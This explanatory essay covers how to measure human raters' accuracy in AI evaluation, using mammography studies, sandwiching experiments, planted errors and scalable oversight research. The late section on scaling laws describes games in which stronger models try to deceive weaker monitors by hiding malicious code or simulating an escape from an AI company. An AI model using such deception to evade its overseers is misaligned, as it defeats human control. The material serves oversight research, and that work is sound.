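In breast screening, researchers can usually find out later whether a radiologist read a real case correctly. If the radiologist sees nothing suspicious and the woman gets a cancer diagnosis within a year, they can count that as a miss. They can therefore compare radiologists' scores on a test set of old mammograms with their accuracy in actual screening.

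*Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared 83 American radiologists' test results with their performance in ordinary work. Each radiologist read one of four test sets of 109 mammograms and decided which women to recall for further examination. Two years later, 48 of them read a fifth set. The records of their ordinary work included an average of about 3,550 mammograms without cancer per radiologist. For the 58 who had seen enough cancers in the three years before the first test, the records also included an average of 26 mammograms with cancer.

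Across all the test sets, the correlation between test and practice was 0.15 for the true-positive rate and 0.14 for the false-positive rate, and neither was clearly different from zero. If both scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.15 means the better of two radiologists on the test is also better in practice about 55% of the time.

The make-up of the test seemed to matter. On two sets with only 15 cancers, a third of them subtle, the correlation for the true-positive rate was 0.46, which would raise the 55% to about 65%. On the sets with 30 cancers it was close to zero. Miglioretti and colleagues point out that obvious cancers can't separate good radiologists from weak ones because nearly everyone finds them, but they have no clear explanation for why fewer cancers should help. Difficult cancers alone weren't enough, since the correlation was −0.51 on a set with 30 cancers that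 were just as hard to find, although only 15 radiologists read that set. The researchers calculated many correlations on small groups, so the 0.46 may be partly luck.

A larger study comes from England, where everyone who reads mammograms for the national screening programme can take a regular test called PERFORMS. *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test* (Chen, James and Jenkins, 2020) compared 452 readers' test results with three years of their work. The correlation was 0.18 for the rate at which they detected cancers, 0.15 for the share of women they recalled, and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who had cancer.

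The test was somewhat better at picking out weak readers. Chen and colleagues compared 56 readers who had scored far below the rest on at least one test with the other 396. In real screening, the low scorers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women and the others found 7.9. At that rate, a low scorer who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would miss three or four more cancers than one of the others. Of the women the low scorers recalled, 14% had cancer, compared with 17% for the others. But at least a quarter of the low scorers found cancers at a higher rate than the average reader in the other group.

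### Why the correlations are so low

Part of the reason is that real performance is also hard to measure. The English study included only readers who had been the first to read at least 4,500 mammograms. A reader with exactly that number would find about 35 cancers, and chance alone would give their detection rate a standard deviation of about 1.3 per 1,000. The actual standard deviation across readers was 1.55 per 1,000. If everyone had read only the minimum, more than two-thirds of the variance in their detection rates would have been luck, and measuring their real performance perfectly would have raised the correlation from 0.18 to about 0.34. Many readers will have read more, so the true correction is probably smaller, but the test scores also contain some luck, which lowers the correlation too.

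Radiologists' accuracy on one kind of real work moderately predicts their accuracy on another. *Radiologists' interpretive skills in screening vs diagnostic mammography* (2016) compared their accuracy on routine screening with their accuracy on diagnostic examinations. The correlations were 0.51 for the true-positive rate and 0.40 for the false-positive rate. A test with a correlation of 0.46 with clinical results would therefore predict them about as well as a radiologist's results in a closely related part of the job.

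Smaller studies have had conflicting results on which test measures predict clinical performance. Miglioretti and colleagues describe a study by Rutter and Taplin in which 27 American radiologists read a test set of 113 mammograms. False-positive rates on the test and in clinical work had a correlation of 0.41, but there was no evidence of a correlation for true-positive rates. Soh and colleagues tested 20 radiologists and found that how often they located the cancers on the test correlated with several clinical results, while their false-positive rate on the test did not.

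Test scores may also indicate who will improve. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers and compared their cancer detection rates in two periods around the year they first took a test. The correlation between the true-positive rate on the test and the change in real detection was 0.69. Readers with more false alarms on the test also tended to improve more, possibly because they had become more willing to recall women, which finds more cancers but also sends more healthy women for further examination.

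### Better or worse than on the test?

On average, the radiologists in the American study looked better in practice than on the test. Their true-positive rate was 87% in practice and 69% on the test, and their false-positive rate was 9% in practice and 26% on the test. But the true-positive rate in practice was based only on women with cancer, while the rate on the test also included healthy women whom an expert panel would have recalled.

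A fairer comparison uses the same mammograms and counts only cancers in both settings. The radiologists caught 72–83% of the cancers on the test sets, and the doctors who had originally read those mammograms in the clinic caught 73–83%. False alarms were less common on the test, at 31–38% of women without cancer compared with 38–53% in the clinic. The clinical figure is far above the usual 9%, so the test sets must have contained an unusually large share of healthy women whom the clinic doctors had recalled. Rereading these mammograms would produce fewer false alarms even if the readers were no more accurate.

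Two studies had the same radiologists read the same mammograms in the clinic and on a test, with different results. In a 2008 study by Gur and colleagues, which Miglioretti and colleagues summarise, nine radiologists performed better and differed less from one another in the clinic than on the laboratory test. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Test Set Mammography Data Can Reasonably Describe Actual Clinical Reporting*, found reasonable agreement between the two settings, at 0.69 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. They suspected that radiologists found more cancers on the test than they would in the clinic.

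### Cancers slipped into routine work

Cancers are much rarer in the clinic than on any of these tests. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. About 35% of the cases on a PERFORMS test are cancers.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. According to Miglioretti and colleagues, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the session.

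People looking for simple targets in a laboratory also miss more of them when the targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared 50% of the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

The hospital study can't prove that rarity caused the extra misses, because the two readings also differed in setting. Some evidence also suggests that rarity doesn't have a general effect. Miglioretti and colleagues cite an experiment by Gur and colleagues in which 14 radiologists read sets of chest images with five different shares of abnormal cases. Their ability to tell abnormal images from normal ones did not change with the share. Radiologists could keep that ability and still miss more cases if they need stronger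 evidence before they flag something rare. But a later analysis found that they were more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rarer, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

A developer's gold set needs many flawed outputs to measure the true-positive rate precisely, but raters who expect flaws may look harder for them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 target outputs are flawed, and raters miss 12% of flaws on a qualification test where half the outputs are flawed. If they miss 30% on the job, as in the hospital study, they will miss 30 flawed outputs instead of the expected 12.

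Evans and colleagues hid the cancers in routine work, which amounts to using honeypots. This method works only if honeypots are a small share of the tasks. Adding 50 flawed honeypots to those 10,000 outputs would raise the share of flawed outputs from 1% to about 1.5%. If one in every 20 tasks were a honeypot and half the honeypots were flawed, the share would be about 3.5%.

### Comparing the two fields

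| Study | Test items and other items | How common cancers were on the test | Accuracy on the other items | Did the ranking of people hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues | Random splits of the same seed questions | Not applicable | Calibration slightly worse than with equal weights | Well enough for performance weights to win in 42 of 49 panels |
| Miglioretti and colleagues | Mostly different mammograms | 14% or 28% | Similar share of cancers caught on the same mammograms | Weakly (0.15 overall, 0.46 on the best sets) |
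| Chen and colleagues | Different mammograms | About 35% | Not directly comparable | Weakly (0.15 to 0.26) |
| Evans and colleagues | Same mammograms | 50% | 30% of cancers missed instead of 12% | Not reported |

Scores predicted performance on other items best when both sets of items came from the same pool, as in Cooke's panels. The mammography results are consistent with this, since the best correlations came from the test sets with the fewest cancers and a good share of subtle ones. But even in those sets, 14% of cases were cancers, about 25 times the rate in the radiologists' own work.

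People don't always perform better when they know they are being tested. Crowd workers may try harder on gold questions they recognise, but a radiologist reading old mammograms knows that no patient will suffer from a mistake. Chen and colleagues suggest this is why recall rates had the weakest correlation in their study. It might also explain why Gur's nine radiologists did better in the clinic, where mistakes could harm patients. Raters of AI output, by contrast, can lose their job for failing a gold question but usually face no consequences for a mistake on a target task.

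It is a weaker assumption that only raters' ranking carries over than that their accuracy does, but the American radiologists' results show that it isn't always safer in practice. As a group, they caught about the same share of cancers on the test as other doctors had caught in the same mammograms in the clinic. But their individual test scores did not predict well who did better at work, partly because each score depended on so few cancers.

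## How can accuracy be checked on the hard tasks themselves?

Researchers could tell how weakly performance on mammography tests predicts performance in real work because a missed cancer usually comes to light later. Few rating tasks reveal the correct answer later, so a developer who wants to know how accurate raters are on hard tasks needs other kinds of evidence, each of which relies on its own assumption.

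### Experts with more time and better tools

The most direct method is to build an expert-checked subset from the target tasks themselves, though this is expensive. The developer draws tasks at random, has experts spend as long as they need on each one, and marks the raters' answers against the experts'. If a rater matches the experts on 80 of 100 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for the rater's agreement rate runs from about 71% to 87%.

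An audit by OpenAI shows why the sample has to be random. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that had come through an earlier review. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, at least six experienced engineers independently examined each of 138 problems, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, such as tests that reject correct programs. But OpenAI had chosen problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. About 82 of the 500 problems are therefore known to be faulty, and nobody examined the other 362 in this audit, so the share of faulty problems could be anywhere from 16% to 89%. If the 138 had been a random sample, the 59.4% would have applied to the whole set, give or take about eight points. (OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates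 that about 30% of the tasks in another set, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.)

If two raters have done every task, the experts' time is best spent checking answers the raters agree on. When a task has two options and the raters disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on disputed tasks is 50% and experts don't need to check it. But a developer who wants to correct the answers has good reason to send experts the disputed ones too.

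All of this assumes that the experts are right. On two-option tasks,

measured accuracy = true accuracy + share of tasks both get wrong − share of tasks only the expert gets wrong.

In the earlier example, the raters are 76% accurate and all give the same wrong answer on 20% of the tasks. If the experts also give that same wrong answer on half of those tasks and make no other mistakes, the raters' measured accuracy is 86% instead of 76%. A larger sample, or more experts who make the same mistakes, would only make the 86% estimate more precise.

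A second opinion from the same pool of people may therefore reveal little. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, looked at answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. When a second contractor rated such answers without help, only 6% got a much lower rating. The researchers also ran an AI critic on answers rated flawless and showed its critique to a contractor if it reported a problem. Of the answers shown with a critique, 24% got a much lower rating. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the critic had already picked out suspicious answers, and some contractors may have believed it when it was wrong. Still, a second person with a new source of information seems to find mistakes that a second person alone would miss.

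It also helps to ask raters what is wrong with an answer, not just whether it is wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) notes that most studies count a judge as correct for rejecting a flawed solution, even if the judge objected to a step that was fine. Its datasets include expert notes on where each flaw lies, so researchers can count only the rejections that identify the real one. Some hard questions, however, are too unclear to use. In a set of 319 medical solutions, experts approved the questions behind only 222 as clear enough. A developer whose random sample contains unclear questions can again report only a range.

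### The sandwiching experiment of 2022

Researchers can also simulate the problem with tasks that experts can mark. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts supervise an AI model that knows more than they do but less than the experts. The non-experts may use the model however they like, but they get no help from the experts, who mark the results at the end. If a method of supervision works under these conditions, it might also work on tasks that no expert can mark. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021 to study scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that may outperform their supervisors.

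Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They used existing answer keys in place of experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One group answered exam questions from a collection called MMLU. Another answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words from a collection called QuALITY, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then 100 others without it.

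| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but each group had only four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group because those two scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, and the design requires non-experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which nobody could show them on the real target tasks.

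Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy here too. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

### Were people judging the model or filling its gaps?

In their work on confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 conversations to find out why people had done so well. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If people had succeeded by questioning the model closely, longer conversations should have produced better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people instead answered the questions they knew and copied the model on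 the rest. Conversation length is weak evidence for this, because people may also talk longer about harder questions. On QuALITY, where nobody had read the stories, length made no clear difference.

Some arithmetic shows that the simple strategy could explain the whole MMLU result. Suppose that people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To get 57.2% right on their own, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they keep those and copy the model on the rest, and the model is right on 57.2% of the rest, they score

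43% + 0.57 × 57.2% = 76%,

almost the same as the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues measured. The close match may be luck, since the model was probably weaker on questions that people found hard. But the strategy clearly becomes less useful as models improve. If the model were right on 95% of the questions, people using it would score about 97%, so their own knowledge would add only two points.

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose two-option questions that few participants could answer unaided, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people from Prolific answered four questions each, and the model was wrong on exactly one of the four. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, less than the 75% they would have got by copying its answers. The half who first read the model's arguments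 for both options reached 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and did better on the questions the model got wrong. Telling people about a possible bonus made no clear difference.

The extended version of the paper makes it possible to separate the questions the model first answered correctly from those it first answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues counted 72 cases, out of a possible 192, in which a participant was right although the model's original answer was wrong. People therefore caught about 38% of the model's mistakes, and we can infer from the overall accuracy that they rejected about 18% of its correct answers. The 38% overstates how well people caught mistakes on their own, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation.

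The main experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got research suggestions from GPT-4. The group with suggestions was right 73% of the time, the group without them 74%, and GPT-4 alone again 75%.

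In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Subject experts judged only 39% of the research suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested two simple kinds of help on people without relevant expertise, so better methods or better-informed raters might do much better.

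An overall accuracy figure can make this kind of supervision look effective when it isn't. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe a judge who believes whatever the AI claims. If the AI is usually right, this judge is too, without supervising anything. They propose measuring how much more a judge believes an AI that argues for the correct answer than one that argues for a wrong answer:

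score difference = log(belief in the correct answer when the AI argues for it) − log(belief in a wrong answer when the AI argues for it).

The difference is 0.29 with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.6, and zero for the judge who believes everything. A developer can get similar information by reporting true-positive and false-positive rates, as long as the sandwiching experiment includes enough cases where the model is wrong.

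Even a convincing success in a sandwiching experiment doesn't test whether the result carries over to tasks that nobody can mark, since these may differ from the experiment's tasks, which experts can mark.

### Planted errors

A developer can measure how many flaws raters catch by planting some in real AI output. Programmatic gold uses the same principle, but people or AI models can plant subtler errors than a simple program can.

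In the OpenAI study, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python also reviewed the altered code. They spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code. AI critics caught many more of the planted bugs than these reviewers. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers' short reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

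It is less clear whether the reviewers' results also apply to ChatGPT's own bugs. McAleese and colleagues had a second collection of natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had noticed during ordinary rating work. The planted bugs were harder to find and more serious than these, so a reviewer's score on planted bugs might underestimate their accuracy on natural ones. But the collection contains only natural bugs that were easy enough for somebody to notice. It leaves out ChatGPT's least visible bugs, which a developer most needs to know about.

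One version of the AI critic, trained mostly on planted bugs, improved on ordinary ChatGPT by a larger margin on planted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned not to mention several types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Human raters who get regular feedback on planted errors could develop the same habit.

The measured detection rate depends heavily on the size of the planted errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts noticed wrong scores from an AI system that rates teaching videos. They detected 29% of the planted errors when the score was two points off, 41% when it was three points off and 55% when it was four points off. With equal numbers of each, the detection rate would be about 42%. If 80% of the system's natural errors were two points off and the rest were evenly split, the same experts would catch about 33%. The experts also did not always act on the problems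 they noticed. After seeing the system's score, they revised 21% of their own ratings when that score was wrong and 17% when it was right.

An inserted error can also be easy to spot because it fits badly with the text around it. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used an AI model to insert 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 computer science papers. Human raters read 50 of the contradictions and judged that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences. A reviewer might notice the poor fit without understanding the contradiction, and then miss the same contradiction in an author's own prose.

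People who plant errors may also forget to create some by deleting information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. A test made only of inserted mistakes would not have revealed this weakness. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

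This matters most when researchers use planted mistakes to estimate how many natural ones a reviewer has missed. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and human researchers confirmed that 263 were real. The checker also found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. If it finds natural mistakes at the same rate, the papers contain about 263/0.6 = 438. If it finds only 40% of the natural ones, they contain about 658. Checking the reported mistakes can't show how many the checker missed. To test the 60% figure, experts would have to search a random sample of the papers thoroughly and see what share of the mistakes they find are on the checker's list.

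### Experts who can only rule out an answer

For some tasks, no single expert knows enough to give the correct answer. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that such partial answers are enough to estimate accuracy.

Suppose each question has *K* possible answers and there is one expert for each answer. For every question, the developer picks an expert at random and asks only whether the answer in that expert's field is correct. A yes gives the developer the correct answer, and a no rules out one of the *K* answers.

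Take a rater who has answered the same questions, and let *q* be the share of the ruled-out answers that the rater avoided. A correct rater always avoids the ruled-out answer. A rater who is wrong has chosen one of *K* − 1 wrong answers, and since the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of these, the rater has chosen it with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If the rater's accuracy is *A*, then

*q* = 1 − (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), so *A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

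If each question has four options and the expert said no on 300 questions, a rater who chose the ruled-out answer on 30 of them has *q* = 90% and an estimated accuracy of 3 × 90% − 2 = 70%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many samples, but a small sample can give an impossible result such as a negative accuracy. Yin and colleagues apply the formula to AI systems, but it works the same way for people.

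Partial answers are less informative than full ones. In the example, the margin of error is about ten points either way, compared with five for 300 full answers. To match those 300, the developer would need

300 × (1 + (*K* − 2)/*A*) = 1,157

partial ones. But the method also produces some full answers. With 400 questions, the experts would say yes to about 100 and no to about 300, and combining the two groups in the best proportions would reduce the margin to about seven points.

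The method gets less precise as the number of fields grows. In one experiment, Yin and colleagues evaluated a model that sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Its estimated accuracy averaged 19% with full answers and 11% with partial answers, with a typical standard deviation of 16 points. With medical abstracts and far more data, the two estimates were 70% and 69%. The researchers generated the yes and no answers from known correct labels instead of asking experts, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how reliable experts would be.

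Mistakes shared by the rater and the experts can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose the rater in the example is still right 70% of the time, but whenever the rater picks a wrong answer, the expert in that field has a 50% chance of wrongly confirming it. Half of the errors the expert would have caught then count as correct answers, and the estimate from the remaining partial answers rises from 70% to 84%. Yin and colleagues mention biased or uncertain experts and overlapping fields as complications the method would need to handle. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, exactly one of which is correct.

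### Waiting for the outcome

For some tasks, the outcome eventually shows whether the rater was right. A program crashes, a forecast comes true or a patient recovers, and the developer can compare that outcome with the rater's prediction. *RLHS* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that helps people shop. Customers who rate its advice immediately can only judge how good it seems, because they haven't yet used the product and found out whether it was what they wanted. Training on immediate ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for raising false hopes. The paper proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice, which saves time but makes the rating depend on the simulation.

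Outcomes can expose shared mistakes, but they usually reveal only one kind of error. Suppose raters approve 800 of 1,000 programs, and 40 of those 800 later fail. The raters were right about the other 760. If the developer throws away the 200 rejected programs, nobody finds out how many would have worked, so the raters' accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%. The developer could narrow this range by running a random sample of the rejected programs in a safe test environment.

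A program that hasn't failed may still contain a fault. If only half of the faults have shown up, the raters wrongly approved 80 programs instead of 40, and the range becomes 72% to 92%. Withdrawn research papers, which Teo and colleagues used as another test of AI reviewers, have the same limitation. If an author withdraws a paper because of an error, that is good evidence that the error is real, but many flawed papers are not withdrawn. Authors may also be more likely to withdraw a paper for an error that is easy to demonstrate.

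Even a clear outcome can mislead about a single judgment. For example, a patient can do badly after sound medical advice or well after careless advice, so a developer has to compare many cases. By the time the results arrive, the AI system that gave the advice may be out of date, and the raters' accuracy may differ on its successor.

Many tasks never produce an outcome. If a rater compares two essays on whether a war was justified, no later event will settle which essay was better. When people act on a safety warning, they remove the evidence that would have shown whether it was correct.

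### Extending a measured trend

If none of these methods works on the hardest tasks, a developer can measure accuracy on easier ones and extrapolate. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) did this for supervision in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having AI models of different abilities play against one another. A "guard" tries to stop a usually stronger "Houdini" from succeeding at a deception, such as hiding malicious code in a program or arguing for a false answer in a debate. The guards were all AI models, so the study provides evidence about the method but not about human raters.

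The researchers gave each model a separate skill rating for each role in each game, on the scale used in chess. If the guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A guard wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating, and 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues then related skill in each game to general ability, measured by users' votes on Chatbot Arena. They assumed that skill stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when more ability no longer helps.

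They used the fitted lines to predict how often a trusted model could successfully supervise one that was 400 points stronger in general ability, through a chain of intermediate models if necessary. The predicted success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate rate is close to chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

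These predictions assume that the lines never level off, although in the researchers' own model they eventually do. Data from before that point can't show where it is. Predictions of human raters' accuracy have the same problem. If raters catch 90% of the flaws in one AI model's output, 85% in its successor's and 80% in the next one's, a straight line predicts 60% four releases later. A curve that levels off at 80% fits the three figures equally well, and so does one that drops to 20% once a model learns to make mistakes that raters find convincing.

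A trend can have a different cause from the one it seems to have. In the hidden-code game, stronger Houdinis won more often because they were more likely to produce malicious code that worked. The guards were no more likely to miss working code when it came from a stronger Houdini, so extrapolating the win rate would not predict how well even stronger models could deceive them.

Despite these limits, a developer can test a fitted curve by using it to predict raters' accuracy on the next model's output, recording the prediction before the model comes out, and then having experts check a random sample. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that even a clear trend in current models doesn't guarantee anything about superhuman ones, and that a method might work only in fields where people know the answers.

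McAleese and colleagues measured how people's accuracy changes as problems get harder. They gave contractors two ChatGPT solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all its tests and one that failed, and 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The contractors' accuracy fell sharply on harder problems, and critiques from an AI model did not help significantly. The researchers had to generate many attempts to find a correct solution to the hardest problems. They could not measure accuracy on problems that ChatGPT never solved, because they had no correct solution to show the contractors.
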